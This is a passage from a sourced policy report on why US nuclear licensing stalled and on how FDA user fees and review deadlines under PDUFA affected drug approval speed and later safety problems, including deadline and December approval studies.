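The NRC's own actions, including design changes it ordered during construction, accounted for no more than two of the five months in the government row. The largest cause was weaker demand. In the 1960s Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. Energy prices rose sharply after 1973 and growth slowed. At 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so a utility that had ordered reactors for the faster rate would not need most of them for a long time. The Harris project's four reactors slipped by an average of 54 months because their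 owner had lowered its demand forecasts.

The timing of orders also points to demand and finance. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974, when newly issued permits had taken about three years. In 1975 and 1976 reviews were shorter, yet utilities canceled more reactors than they ordered. They had also postponed 27 of the 40 reactors in the applications accepted in 1974. Among those applications, the ones left on schedule took about 27 months to win a permit, while the ones postponed but not canceled took about 44, so the average review time partly reflects the utilities' own postponements. *Nuclear regulation*, a history in the *Natural Resources Journal*, also attributes the delays after 1974 to utilities. It finds that before 1972, bottlenecks among equipment suppliers were as bad as those in licensing.

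Ehrlich considered whether regulation might still have caused some of the financial trouble by making investors nervous. He cited a study by New York's utility regulator, which found that investors treated utilities the same whether they used coal or nuclear fuel. He also noted that most of the financing delays came in late 1974 and early 1975, when utilities of all kinds struggled to borrow.

However, his study measures delay against the schedule a utility announced when it received its permit, so it doesn't count any extra time the utility allowed from the start because it expected strict rules. Reactors completed in the early 1970s had taken about five years to build, and utilities expected those due in the next several years to take about seven and a half. The study cannot show how much of that increase came from stricter rules and how much from larger plants. It also appeared just before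 Three Mile Island, so it leaves out the changes the NRC ordered afterwards.

### Slow reviews and changing rules

A long permit review delays a project before the utility has spent much on it. If the rules change during construction, the builder may have to tear out finished work while interest builds up on everything already spent. Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay cost a large reactor about $250,000 in interest before the permit and $5.4 million during construction. By his method, a year's delay to a $1.3 billion plant that was 40 percent complete cost about $48 million in interest at 9 percent, and would have cost $79 million at 15 percent, close to what many companies paid to borrow in the early 1980s.

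Some of the changes were cheap and clearly justified. In 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The fire rules that followed cost about $1 million per reactor, less than 0.1 percent of the price of a new plant. Other changes cost far more, and the owner of the Indian Point plant in New York shut it down rather than add the emergency cooling that regulators demanded.

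Reactors did become much more expensive. In 1963 General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for about $128,000 per megawatt. Ehrlich used a figure of $1.2 million per megawatt for a plant in the late 1970s, more than nine times as much, while consumer prices had roughly doubled. The comparison exaggerates the increase because General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek. Slow reviews can explain only a small part of the increase, since Ehrlich calculated that an 18-month delay added about 7 percent to the cost of a reactor's electricity. Changing rules probably explain more, as do larger and more complex designs, poor project management and the cost of borrowing.

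Review capacity therefore limited how quickly utilities could get permits in the late 1960s, but it is a poor explanation for the standstill that followed. By the late 1970s the NRC was receiving only a handful of applications a year, and faster reviews would not have made utilities want plants they did not need and struggled to pay for. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, considered nuclear power an option no utility would take seriously. Uncertainty about future rules still mattered, because it made an expensive plant riskier to order.

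### Approving designs and sites in advance

Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by settling the design before construction began. They had some evidence that this would also save staff time. In the 1970s several utilities applied to build the same Westinghouse-based plant, known as SNUPPS, at different sites, and the work of a safety review fell from 10 staff-years per application to 2.5. But Keller found that permit reviews for plants with standard designs still took 18 to 34 months, as long as other permit reviews. The standard designs covered only part of each plant, and the staff had to check that the rest would fit both the standard part and the site.

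The 1978 bill would have let the NRC approve complete designs and sites in advance. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* explained that a design approval would last five years and that the NRC could extend it any number of times. Congress did not pass the bill. In 1989 the NRC put similar ideas into its own rules, known as Part 52, which it is now rewriting under a 2025 presidential order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

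Part 52 created three kinds of approval. A manufacturer can have a standard design certified for 15 years, during which the NRC can order changes only on limited grounds. A utility can obtain an early site permit, valid for 10 to 20 years, before it has chosen a reactor. It can then apply for a combined license to build and run the plant. If the application uses a certified design and an approved site, opponents generally cannot reopen questions the NRC has already settled. Before loading fuel, the utility must show that the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the license.

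This approach requires much more design work at the start. The NRC's commissioners, its staff and the manufacturers disagreed for a long time about how much detail an application should contain. They settled on an "essentially complete design", with the most detail for the parts most important to safety.

The NRC certified two designs under Part 52 in 1997 and a third in 1999, but no company applied for a combined license until 2007. Advance approval saves money only if a company later builds the plant. Ehrlich had calculated from NRC data that four or five utilities needed to use a standard design before the savings made up for the staff time spent approving it. He also warned that the work for an early site review could cost a utility more than $10 million, and that the review would help only companies able to plan a reactor well before they needed one. Few American utilities were in that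 position in the 1990s. Many had spare generating capacity, and those that needed more could build a gas-fired plant in a few years for much less.

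## User fees and review deadlines at the FDA since 1992

In 1992 drug companies were filing about a hundred applications a year and were willing to pay for faster decisions, whereas American utilities had long since stopped ordering reactors. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to act on most applications by fixed deadlines. Congress has renewed the arrangement six times.

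### What companies pay and what the FDA promises

A company pays a fee when it files a drug application. In 1993 this was $100,000 for an application with data from human trials. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a rate of $4,600,753 for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases can obtain waivers or exemptions. Companies also pay an annual fee for each approved prescription drug, now $416,857. Until the 2017 renewal, they paid a third fee on their factories.

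The law sets a target for total fee revenue, and the FDA sets rates so that application fees bring in 20 percent and annual fees 80 percent. A year with few applications therefore costs the agency little revenue. The base amount for fiscal 2027 is $1.515 billion, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

At first, the FDA could spend user fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. The 2002 renewal allowed spending on safety monitoring for up to three years after approval, and the 2007 renewal removed that limit. Fees now generally cover a drug's whole life cycle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

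Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money. The FDA may collect fees only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a legal minimum, and it must keep spending a minimum amount of public money on drug review. BIO concludes that fees add to the agency's total resources. These requirements protect the amount of public money but not its share of the budget.

Each renewal consists of a statute on fees and a letter in which the FDA commits to goals it has negotiated with the industry. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets these review clocks, each of which the agency should meet for 90 percent of applications:

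| Type of application | Priority | Standard | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compound or new biologic | 6 months | 10 months | 60 days after the FDA receives it |
| Other new drug application | 6 months | 10 months | On receipt |
| Resubmission with minor changes | 2 months | 2 months | On receipt |
| Any other resubmission | 6 months | 6 months | On receipt |

The goal for standard reviews was originally twelve months, and the 1997 renewal began to lower it to ten. Since the 2012 renewal, the clock for new compounds and biologics has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The goal for these products is therefore a decision within eight months of the day the application is submitted for priority reviews, and within twelve months for standard reviews.

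The FDA can extend its review deadline by three months if a company submits major new material, such as another trial report, or if the agency needs to inspect a factory that the company failed to list. It can extend the deadline for new material only once per review round, and should normally do so only if that material could lead to approval in the same round.

The FDA's goal is to "review and act on" an application by a deadline, which means sending the company either an approval letter or a list of problems. The FDA can therefore meet every deadline without approving any drugs. If the company fixes the problems and resubmits, a new deadline applies.

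If the FDA misses its deadline, the drug is neither approved nor refused, the company gets no refund, and the review continues. But the agency must report missed goals to Congress and negotiate the next five years of fees with the companies whose reviews were late. The FDA's medical device program has a more direct incentive. Letters from the health secretary in the Congressional Record's *Food and Drug Administration User Fee Reauthorization* (2022) explain that the agency could collect up to $116 million more from device makers if it met specific goals.

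### Staff, backlog and approval times

The FDA's review program nearly doubled its staff in the first ten years of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* states that it cleared its backlog in the first few years, while the share of applications it aimed to review on time rose in steps to 90 percent. The median approval time fell from 24 months in 1987–92 to 15 months under the first act and 12 months under the second.

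Approval times had been falling since at least 1979, so fees cannot explain the whole drop. To separate the two, Berndt and colleagues used FDA records on 662 drugs and biologics that companies filed between October 1979 and September 2002 and that won approval by May 2004. Companies had filed 321 of them before PDUFA and 341 afterwards. The study fitted this equation:

log(months from filing to approval) = a + b × year + c × PDUFA years under the first act + d × PDUFA years under the second act + other factors

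PDUFA years count from 1992. The number b measures the decline that was already under way, while c and d measure any extra yearly decline under each act. The other factors include the type of disease, the length of the human trials, whether the company was American and whether the drug had priority status. They matter because the mix of drugs changed. AIDS drugs, for example, often got priority, and priority drugs took 61 percent as long as comparable standard ones.

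The study found that approval times, which had already been falling by about 1.7 percent a year, fell by an additional 7.6 percent or so a year under the first act and 3.6 percent under the second. It then set these additional declines, c and d, to zero to estimate approval times without PDUFA. The table gives the predicted months to approval for a drug with average characteristics.

| Year | With PDUFA | Without PDUFA |
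|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1997 | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| 2002 | 14.2 | 20.4 |

By 2002, approval times had fallen by ten months, or about 42 percent. PDUFA accounted for 62 percent of that fall, and for 80 percent of the fall up to 1997. The study found that PDUFA had no appreciable effect on the length of human trials.

The estimate of the total effect is more reliable than the estimates of each act's separate effect. The predicted time jumps from 14.9 months in 1997 to 17.6 in 1998 because the equation starts multiplying the PDUFA years by a smaller number in 1998. It then falls to 14.2. In the underlying records, the average time was 18.6 months under the first act and 16.1 under the second.

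The estimate also assumes that the earlier decline would have continued at the same rate. If other reforms sped up approvals after 1992, such as the new rules for life-threatening diseases, the estimate of PDUFA's effect includes much of theirs. The study can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra reviewers, because both arrived together. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found that reviews got faster as staff grew, regardless of who paid the staff, which suggests that hiring accounted for much of the speedup.

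### First-round approvals and the race with other countries

Under the first user fee act, the FDA met its goal of acting on 90 percent of standard applications within twelve months. But only 14 percent of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved within that time. Berndt and colleagues found that a tenth of approvals took more than 42 months. Much of the extra time was spent on further rounds of review, in which companies had to answer the FDA's objections.

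First-round approval is now common. For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives preliminary rates of 76 percent for priority drugs and 68 percent for standard ones. In the 1970s the agency sent nearly every application back for more data. The 2012 renewal added meetings during the review so that companies would learn of problems earlier, but first-round approval rates have not risen steadily over the past decade. The priority rate was 85 percent for applications filed in 2015, and the standard rate fell from 66 percent that year to 50 percent in 2020 before recovering.

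Median approval times have also barely changed. From 2016 to 2025, the median for priority applications was exactly 8.0 months in seven of the ten years, and the median for standard applications was usually close to 12. The deadlines for new compounds are also 8 and 12 months from submission. In 2023 the standard median rose to 15 months, which matches the twelve-month deadline plus one extension, and the FDA attributes the rise partly to extensions. Reviewers evidently work to these deadlines, so hiring more of them today would probably do little to shorten the typical approval time unless the FDA also agreed to shorter deadlines.

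Before PDUFA, companies launched more than 70 percent of new medicines abroad first, according to BIO, and almost 60 percent had been on sale abroad for more than a year before the FDA approved them. BIO now describes the United States as "routinely the first country" to approve new drugs, but it gives no figures and no separate comparison with Europe. A shift toward earlier American approval is plausible, since British approvals were already slower than American ones by 1994. But where a drug is first approved also depends on where its maker files first, and high American prices are a good reason to file in the United States first. Earlier access is therefore weak evidence that the FDA reviews drugs faster than European regulators do.

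### The dispute over industry money

Fees paid for 47 percent of the cost of drug review in 2002 and now pay for more than 75 percent. The share is higher in the Office of New Drugs, which employs many of the medical reviewers. In fiscal 2025, fees paid for about 1,224 of the 1,313 full-time posts that the office devoted to PDUFA work.

The FDA loses its authority to collect fees if Congress fails to renew the act on time. At the end of fiscal 2025 it had $414 million in unspent fees, enough for less than four months of spending at that year's rate. BIO reports that, in earlier renewal cycles, officials prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the expiry date approached.

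Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, has repeatedly argued that the fees let industry capture the FDA, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks stakeholder consultation on prescription drug user fee reauthorization*. The way the agency sets its goals lends this some support. The 2022 letters to Congress describe how it "solicited input" from patients, consumers and researchers but "negotiated with" drug companies.

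On April 20, 2026, FDA officials met with consumer groups to explain the next proposed agreement (FDA, 2026). The groups raised concerns about public health and transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access to data. After the negotiations had closed, advocates also asked whether the agency would publish the proposed changes to the statute along with its goals, and the FDA agreed only to consider doing so.

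Defenders reply that a company owes the application fee when it files, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. BIO adds that fees don't change any safety standard. Each approved drug then brings in an annual fee of more than $400,000, but the agency still has little financial reason to approve any particular drug. The law sets the total revenue separately, so another approval mostly spreads the same bill over more products.

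Companies can still influence what the FDA spends its time on. For the first ten years, their fees paid for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring those already on sale, and the program's main goals are about review speed. The program must also be renewed every five years, which gives companies more influence over the agency's budget than patients have. Whether the deadlines made approved drugs less safe is a separate question.

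Marty Makary suggested lowering the fees while he was FDA commissioner, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Replacing them entirely would cost taxpayers about $1.5 billion a year at the 2025 level of collections. If Congress cut the fees without replacing the lost revenue, the FDA would have to employ fewer reviewers or review drugs more slowly.

### After the staff cuts of 2025

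In spring 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers, but many employees left anyway, and hiring slowed. In fiscal 2024 the FDA filled 100 of the posts created by the 2022 renewal, but in fiscal 2025 it filled only 24.

The Office of New Drugs reported that its full-time posts on PDUFA work fell by less than 2 percent from the year before. The FDA calculates these posts from hours worked, so the figure may understate the loss of staff if it includes hours that employees worked before they left. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

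At first, the FDA still met most of its main deadlines after the cuts. It met all ten of its review goals for applications filed in fiscal 2024, many of which came due after the cuts. For applications filed in fiscal 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten goals as of September 30, 2025. In each of the other two categories, one late decision out of six or seven put the on-time rate below the 90 percent goal. All 22 of its decisions on new compounds and biologics were on time. It also kept up with requests to change how companies make approved drugs, even though the number of requests needing advance approval was a third above its five-year average.

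These early figures leave out most standard reviews, because 26 of the 30 standard applications for new compounds and biologics were still pending within their deadlines at that date. The FDA was also missing some of its goals for meetings and written advice, which companies need while they plan their trials. The cuts do not fully explain this problem, since the agency had missed seven of 32 such goals for requests from fiscal 2024.

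In 2025 FDA commissioner Makary introduced national priority vouchers, which offered decisions within one to two months, much faster than PDUFA requires. They went to selected drugs that served national goals, such as manufacturing in the United States. Without more staff, such reviews take time from other applications. By November 2026 the agency appeared to have quietly paused the program (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

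The FDA has also turned to AI to save staff time. In June 2025 it gave employees Elsa, a tool based on a language model, for tasks such as summarizing reports of side effects. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials has since made the pace of the agency's wider AI plans uncertain. The center that reviews biologics had already stopped modernizing its computer systems, on the new administration's instructions. By law, the FDA must report each year how the staff hours needed for each type of application have changed. If AI increases review capacity, those hours should fall, but they would also fall if reviewers examined less.

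The agency has no permanent head. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time in December 2026, and some analysts expect no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The vacancy may matter less for ordinary reviews than it appears to. Berndt and colleagues tested whether earlier vacancies had slowed approvals and got conflicting results. In one version, approvals took 48 percent longer if a vacancy occurred at any point during the review, which they considered implausible. A slow review is more likely to overlap with a vacancy because it lasts longer. FDA and industry officials also doubted that a commissioner's absence had much effect on daily work.

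### The renewal due in 2027

PDUFA's current term ends on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry had finished their technical talks by May 15, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, and Congress should receive the final proposal by January 15, 2027. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the draft keeps the existing goals for new drug applications.

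The proposed PDUFA VIII commitment letter would give the FDA another way to extend a review. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency could add three months after a factory inspection if the company responded to the problems found. This could let the FDA approve a drug in the first round that it would otherwise have sent back. Approval would come later than the original date but probably sooner than after a resubmission, which has its own review deadline of up to six months. An outside assessor would also examine why applications fail in the first round and why the agency misses its deadlines.

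Separate changes to the statute would halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early-stage trial begun in the United States after October 1, 2027. The discount is meant to bring research back to the country and would not speed up reviews. Unless Congress also lowers the revenue target, other companies would have to cover the lost revenue.

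## Whether faster drug review cost safety

Between 1991 and 2002 the FDA cut the average approval time for new drugs by about ten months, largely because of user fees and the deadlines that came with them. A slower review would also have missed some harms, because the last phase of trials involves at most a few thousand patients, and a side effect that strikes one patient in 20,000 usually shows up only after a drug goes on sale. Faster review makes drugs less safe only if reviewers miss harms they would otherwise have caught, or leave out warnings that doctors needed.

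Researchers look for such harms in the years after approval by counting drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, drugs given a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and adverse reactions that patients, doctors and companies report to the FDA. But withdrawals are rare, new warnings depend partly on how hard the FDA looks for problems, and reports rise with the number of people who take the drug.

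### Approvals that bunch before a deadline

A missed deadline is visible immediately and can endanger the agency's fees, while the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested whether this difference affected when the FDA made decisions in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. For 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review in each month after a company applied. The estimates account for the size of the FDA's drug center and for differences among the 50 largest companies.

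Before 1992, approvals did not cluster around the months that later became deadlines. Afterwards, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug in the sixth month of review, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first user fee act. After 1997 the goal became ten months, and the peak moved to the tenth month.

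That move is good evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching, because there is no obvious reason other reforms of the time would have shifted the peak by two months. The estimates also show smaller peaks in the ninth month for priority drugs and the thirteenth for standard ones. These peaks come three months after the deadlines, so they probably reflect extensions.

Bunching does no harm if reviewers have finished their work and are waiting for the deadline. Researchers had to follow the drugs after approval to find out whether reviewers had rushed.

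### What happened to the drugs approved at the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first such comparison, *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Using new drugs approved since 1950, they found that approvals bunched before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more withdrawals, boxed warnings and discontinued dosage forms, such as a tablet strength that the company stopped selling.

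The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and three FDA officials challenged the study in a letter to the journal. The 2012 study repeated the comparison over a longer period, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007.

| Problem after approval | Odds ratio in 2008 | Odds ratio in 2012 | 95% range in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
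| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges follow from the standard errors that Carpenter and colleagues report. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups. If 2 percent of the other drugs left the market for safety reasons, a ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12 percent of the deadline drugs did.

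The findings on withdrawals and boxed warnings held in the longer study. The finding on dosage forms held for standard drugs but not for drugs as a whole. It was the weakest sign of danger, since companies often drop a dosage form because of low sales. The 2012 study also counted safety alerts and found about 1.7 times as many for deadline drugs.

The range for withdrawals is wide because few drugs were withdrawn. The data are consistent with either a modest increase in risk or a very large one, so the figure of 6.9 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

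Two later studies disagree, although they cover some of the same drugs. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a study by FDA officials, used the agency's internal records on 219 new drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. It found no link between when in the review period a drug was approved and whether it later received a boxed warning or was withdrawn. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

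Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. RAPS reports that they found significantly more safety events among products approved near a deadline. Of the 123 safety events, 59 were FDA safety communications, a milder kind of warning that the FDA officials did not count, and only three were withdrawals. The study supports a link between deadlines and later warnings but adds little evidence about withdrawals.

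### How deadline drugs differ from the others

Drugs were not randomly assigned to be approved at a deadline. If the drugs approved at a deadline were riskier to begin with, they would have had more problems even if their review had not been rushed.

Carpenter and colleagues first adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's record of approvals and the year it applied. They then matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, to reduce the influence of drugs that had no close counterpart. None of their analyses showed significantly fewer safety problems among deadline drugs. However, matching cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

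One such difference is how many people take a drug. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found that drugs prescribed more often soon after launch were more likely to receive boxed warnings later. Wide use exposes rare side effects. The 2012 comparison did not adjust for the number of prescriptions, so if the FDA tends to approve drugs that become widely prescribed at their first deadline, some of the extra warnings may reflect wider use.

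In the FDA officials' study, priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning. Priority drugs treat more serious conditions, and the officials told RAPS that more inherent risk is acceptable in them. Priority status does not explain the earlier result, because Carpenter's team found no difference between priority and standard drugs in how deadlines affected withdrawals or warnings.

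The comparison group raises a harder problem. Douglas Throckmorton, then deputy director of the FDA's drug center, objected in 2008 that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline. Yet only 14 percent of standard approvals under the first user fee act came within twelve months of filing. Both can be true if the FDA was also counting the new deadlines set when a company resubmits a drug. Carpenter's team counted months from the first submission, so many of their "other" drugs were probably ones the FDA had sent back at least once.

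In that case, the study largely compares drugs approved in one round with drugs that went through several. The first-round drugs had more problems, even though the drugs sent back had known defects and might have been expected to turn out worse. This suggests that further review did some good. But it doesn't show that two more months before the first deadline would have helped too, because later rounds usually bring new data as well as more time.

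In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and described a rush to finish drug labels, which is some evidence that the end of a review was rushed. A label tells doctors the dose, the main risks and which patients should avoid the drug, so a hurried label could lead to a boxed warning later even if the FDA was right to approve the drug.

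Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often on drugs that faced deadlines than on earlier drugs. These committees spend much of their time on labels. In 2008 they discussed the label at all 26 of their meetings on new drugs, and the discussion was brief at only two. The evidence that drugs approved right at the deadline missed committee review is weaker, appearing in only one of two statistical models.

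### The year-end rush

Calendar deadlines offer a cleaner test because they do not depend on whether a drug is ready. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, as well as before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia.

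User fee deadlines cannot explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. More likely, regulators want to finish pending work before a break. They also approved especially many drugs in December in years when they had approved few before then.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse reactions than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, in both the United States and Europe. The European result is statistically significant by the usual standard, while the American one falls just short. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the American result is the more certain of the two. Drugs approved shortly before Thanksgiving also had more reported reactions in the United States, but not in Europe, where the holiday isn't celebrated.

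Cohen and colleagues then checked whether the drugs approved in December were different. They were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they act on the body, and adjusting for the size of the American market did not remove the result. American drugs whose filing dates put their deadlines in December had no more adverse reactions than others, regardless of when the FDA approved them, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to get a lax December review.

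With these checks, differences between the drugs themselves are a less convincing explanation than in the deadline studies. The checks cannot rule that explanation out, because regulators still choose which pending drugs to approve before the holidays and which to leave until January. The results for years with busy Decembers suggest hurried work. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, the number of reported reactions per December drug was about 10 percent higher.

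Cohen's team suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or re-examining in January the drugs approved in the rush. Either would delay some drugs by a few weeks. Spreading approvals more evenly would give reviewers more time per drug at the busiest times without adding to their annual workload.

### Review speed and adverse reactions

Other researchers have compared fast reviews with slow ones, whether or not a deadline was near. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and counted the serious adverse reactions reported for each. Olson adjusted for how many people used each drug, for their age, sex and medical conditions, and for the drug's novelty and when it had gone on sale abroad.

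*Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped pay for the work, counts 96,751 reported serious reactions to the 310 drugs in their first two years on the market, of which 17,797 ended in death. It links a review ten months shorter to 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths. For the average drug, an 11 percent increase is about six more reported deaths over two years.

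Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved from 1996. The effect of faster review is therefore hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed during the decade. If doctors became more willing to report adverse reactions, for example, later drugs would look more dangerous than earlier ones even if they were equally safe.

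*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. Of the 748 new drugs in the sample, approved between 1975 and 2009, 114 received boxed warnings and 32 left the market for safety reasons, according to the medical newspaper The Hospitalist. The rate of boxed warnings or safety withdrawals was 21.2 per 100 drugs before the act and 26.7 per 100 after it. Both rates are higher than the raw counts imply, presumably because they allow for drugs that have not been on sale long enough for problems to emerge.

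The rise is real but hard to attribute to review speed. The researchers, quoted by the doctors' group PNHP, said that shorter reviews "possibly" contributed, along with the FDA's greater power to demand studies after approval. An agency that orders more studies will find more side effects. Begosh and colleagues, whose team included an FDA economist, made a similar before-and-after comparison and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons of drugs approved in the same years.

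### More reviewers or tighter deadlines?

No study has observed the FDA's deadlines without its extra staff, but the safety studies offer some clues about which mattered.

All 337 drugs in Carpenter's safety comparison reached the market after user fees had begun to pay for more reviewers, so the extra staff cannot easily explain why problems clustered among the drugs approved just before a deadline. After Olson accounted for review speed, user fees had little further association with adverse reactions. This is evidence against the fear that reviewers became much more lenient because companies were paying their salaries.

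In principle, more staff can shorten a review without reducing the work that goes into it, because applications spend less time waiting unread. So if Olson's result is causal, faster reviews must do harm either by reducing examination or by cutting short something else that happens during a delay.

Delay may protect Americans because patients abroad try the drug first, and any harm to them warns American doctors. This happened in the 1970s with the heart drug practolol in Britain. Olson found more adverse reactions to drugs that reached the United States soon after other countries, which fits this explanation, but also more reactions to drugs launched abroad first, which does not. To the extent that delay works this way, it makes Americans safer by exposing foreign patients to the risk first, and it cannot protect everyone if all countries wait for one another.

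The evidence on hurried work is more consistent. It comes from two kinds of deadline, and in the December data the problem is worse when the workload is heavier. Hiring reviewers to clear a queue probably reduces safety very little. Rushing the last weeks of a review probably does reduce it, though by how much is very uncertain.

### Life-years gained and lost

Faster approval also helps patients who would otherwise have waited. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh this benefit against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that the first two user fee acts produced benefits worth $14–31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They estimated that all the harm from nine drugs that later left the market amounted to no more than about 56,000 life-years.

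The benefit figure is an economic estimate rather than a count of patients who lived longer, and it includes $7–11 billion in higher profits for drug companies. The patients' share, $7–20 billion, is equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the estimated loss.

The estimate of harm is much less reliable because it is based on voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most adverse reactions. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks, and Philipson's team attributed 1,349 deaths to it. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues used medical records from a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. They assumed that 44 percent were fatal, which would mean about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Another FDA official dismissed these figures as the product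 of a model built on assumptions.

Philipson's team estimated that each person killed by Vioxx lost 16.2 years of life. Applying that estimate to Graham's figures gives between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years lost, at least twice the highest estimate of the fee program's gains. A single widely used drug could therefore turn the program's net gain into a net loss.

But this attributes every Vioxx death to faster review, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. If approval had come half a year later, faster review would account for roughly a tenth of the deaths, or 63,000 to 100,000 life-years, assuming steady sales over the about five years Vioxx was on the market. That loss is below the program's estimated total benefit and near the low end of the patients' share. The balance depends mostly on whether more time would have led reviewers to refuse the drug or restrict its use, and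 nobody has shown that it would. The FDA officials who studied 219 drugs concluded that later safety problems generally could not be detected in the data available during review.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated the harm from the December rush. American and European regulators together approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reported adverse reactions. Twenty percent more reports per drug would mean about 18,500 extra reports a year, of which 7.6 percent, or about 1,400, would involve a death. Under other assumptions, the number involving a death rises to 9,000. The calculation counts each reported death as caused by the drug, which inflates the total, but many real reactions go unreported.

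The year-end rush to approve drugs is harder to justify than faster review in general. User fees brought drugs to patients many months sooner, a benefit that can outweigh considerable harm. Approving a drug in late December instead of January gets it to patients only a few weeks sooner.

### Approving drugs on earlier evidence

Some drugs reach the market sooner because the FDA requires less evidence before approval. Under accelerated approval, it initially accepts an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. Any added risk then comes from shorter or smaller trials, and a longer review of the same data might not reduce it.

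*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them, usually within about two years. Most actions added to the warnings on the label. Six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way, so it cannot show that accelerated approval made these drugs more dangerous. Downing and colleagues did find more safety events after accelerated approval among drugs of all kinds.

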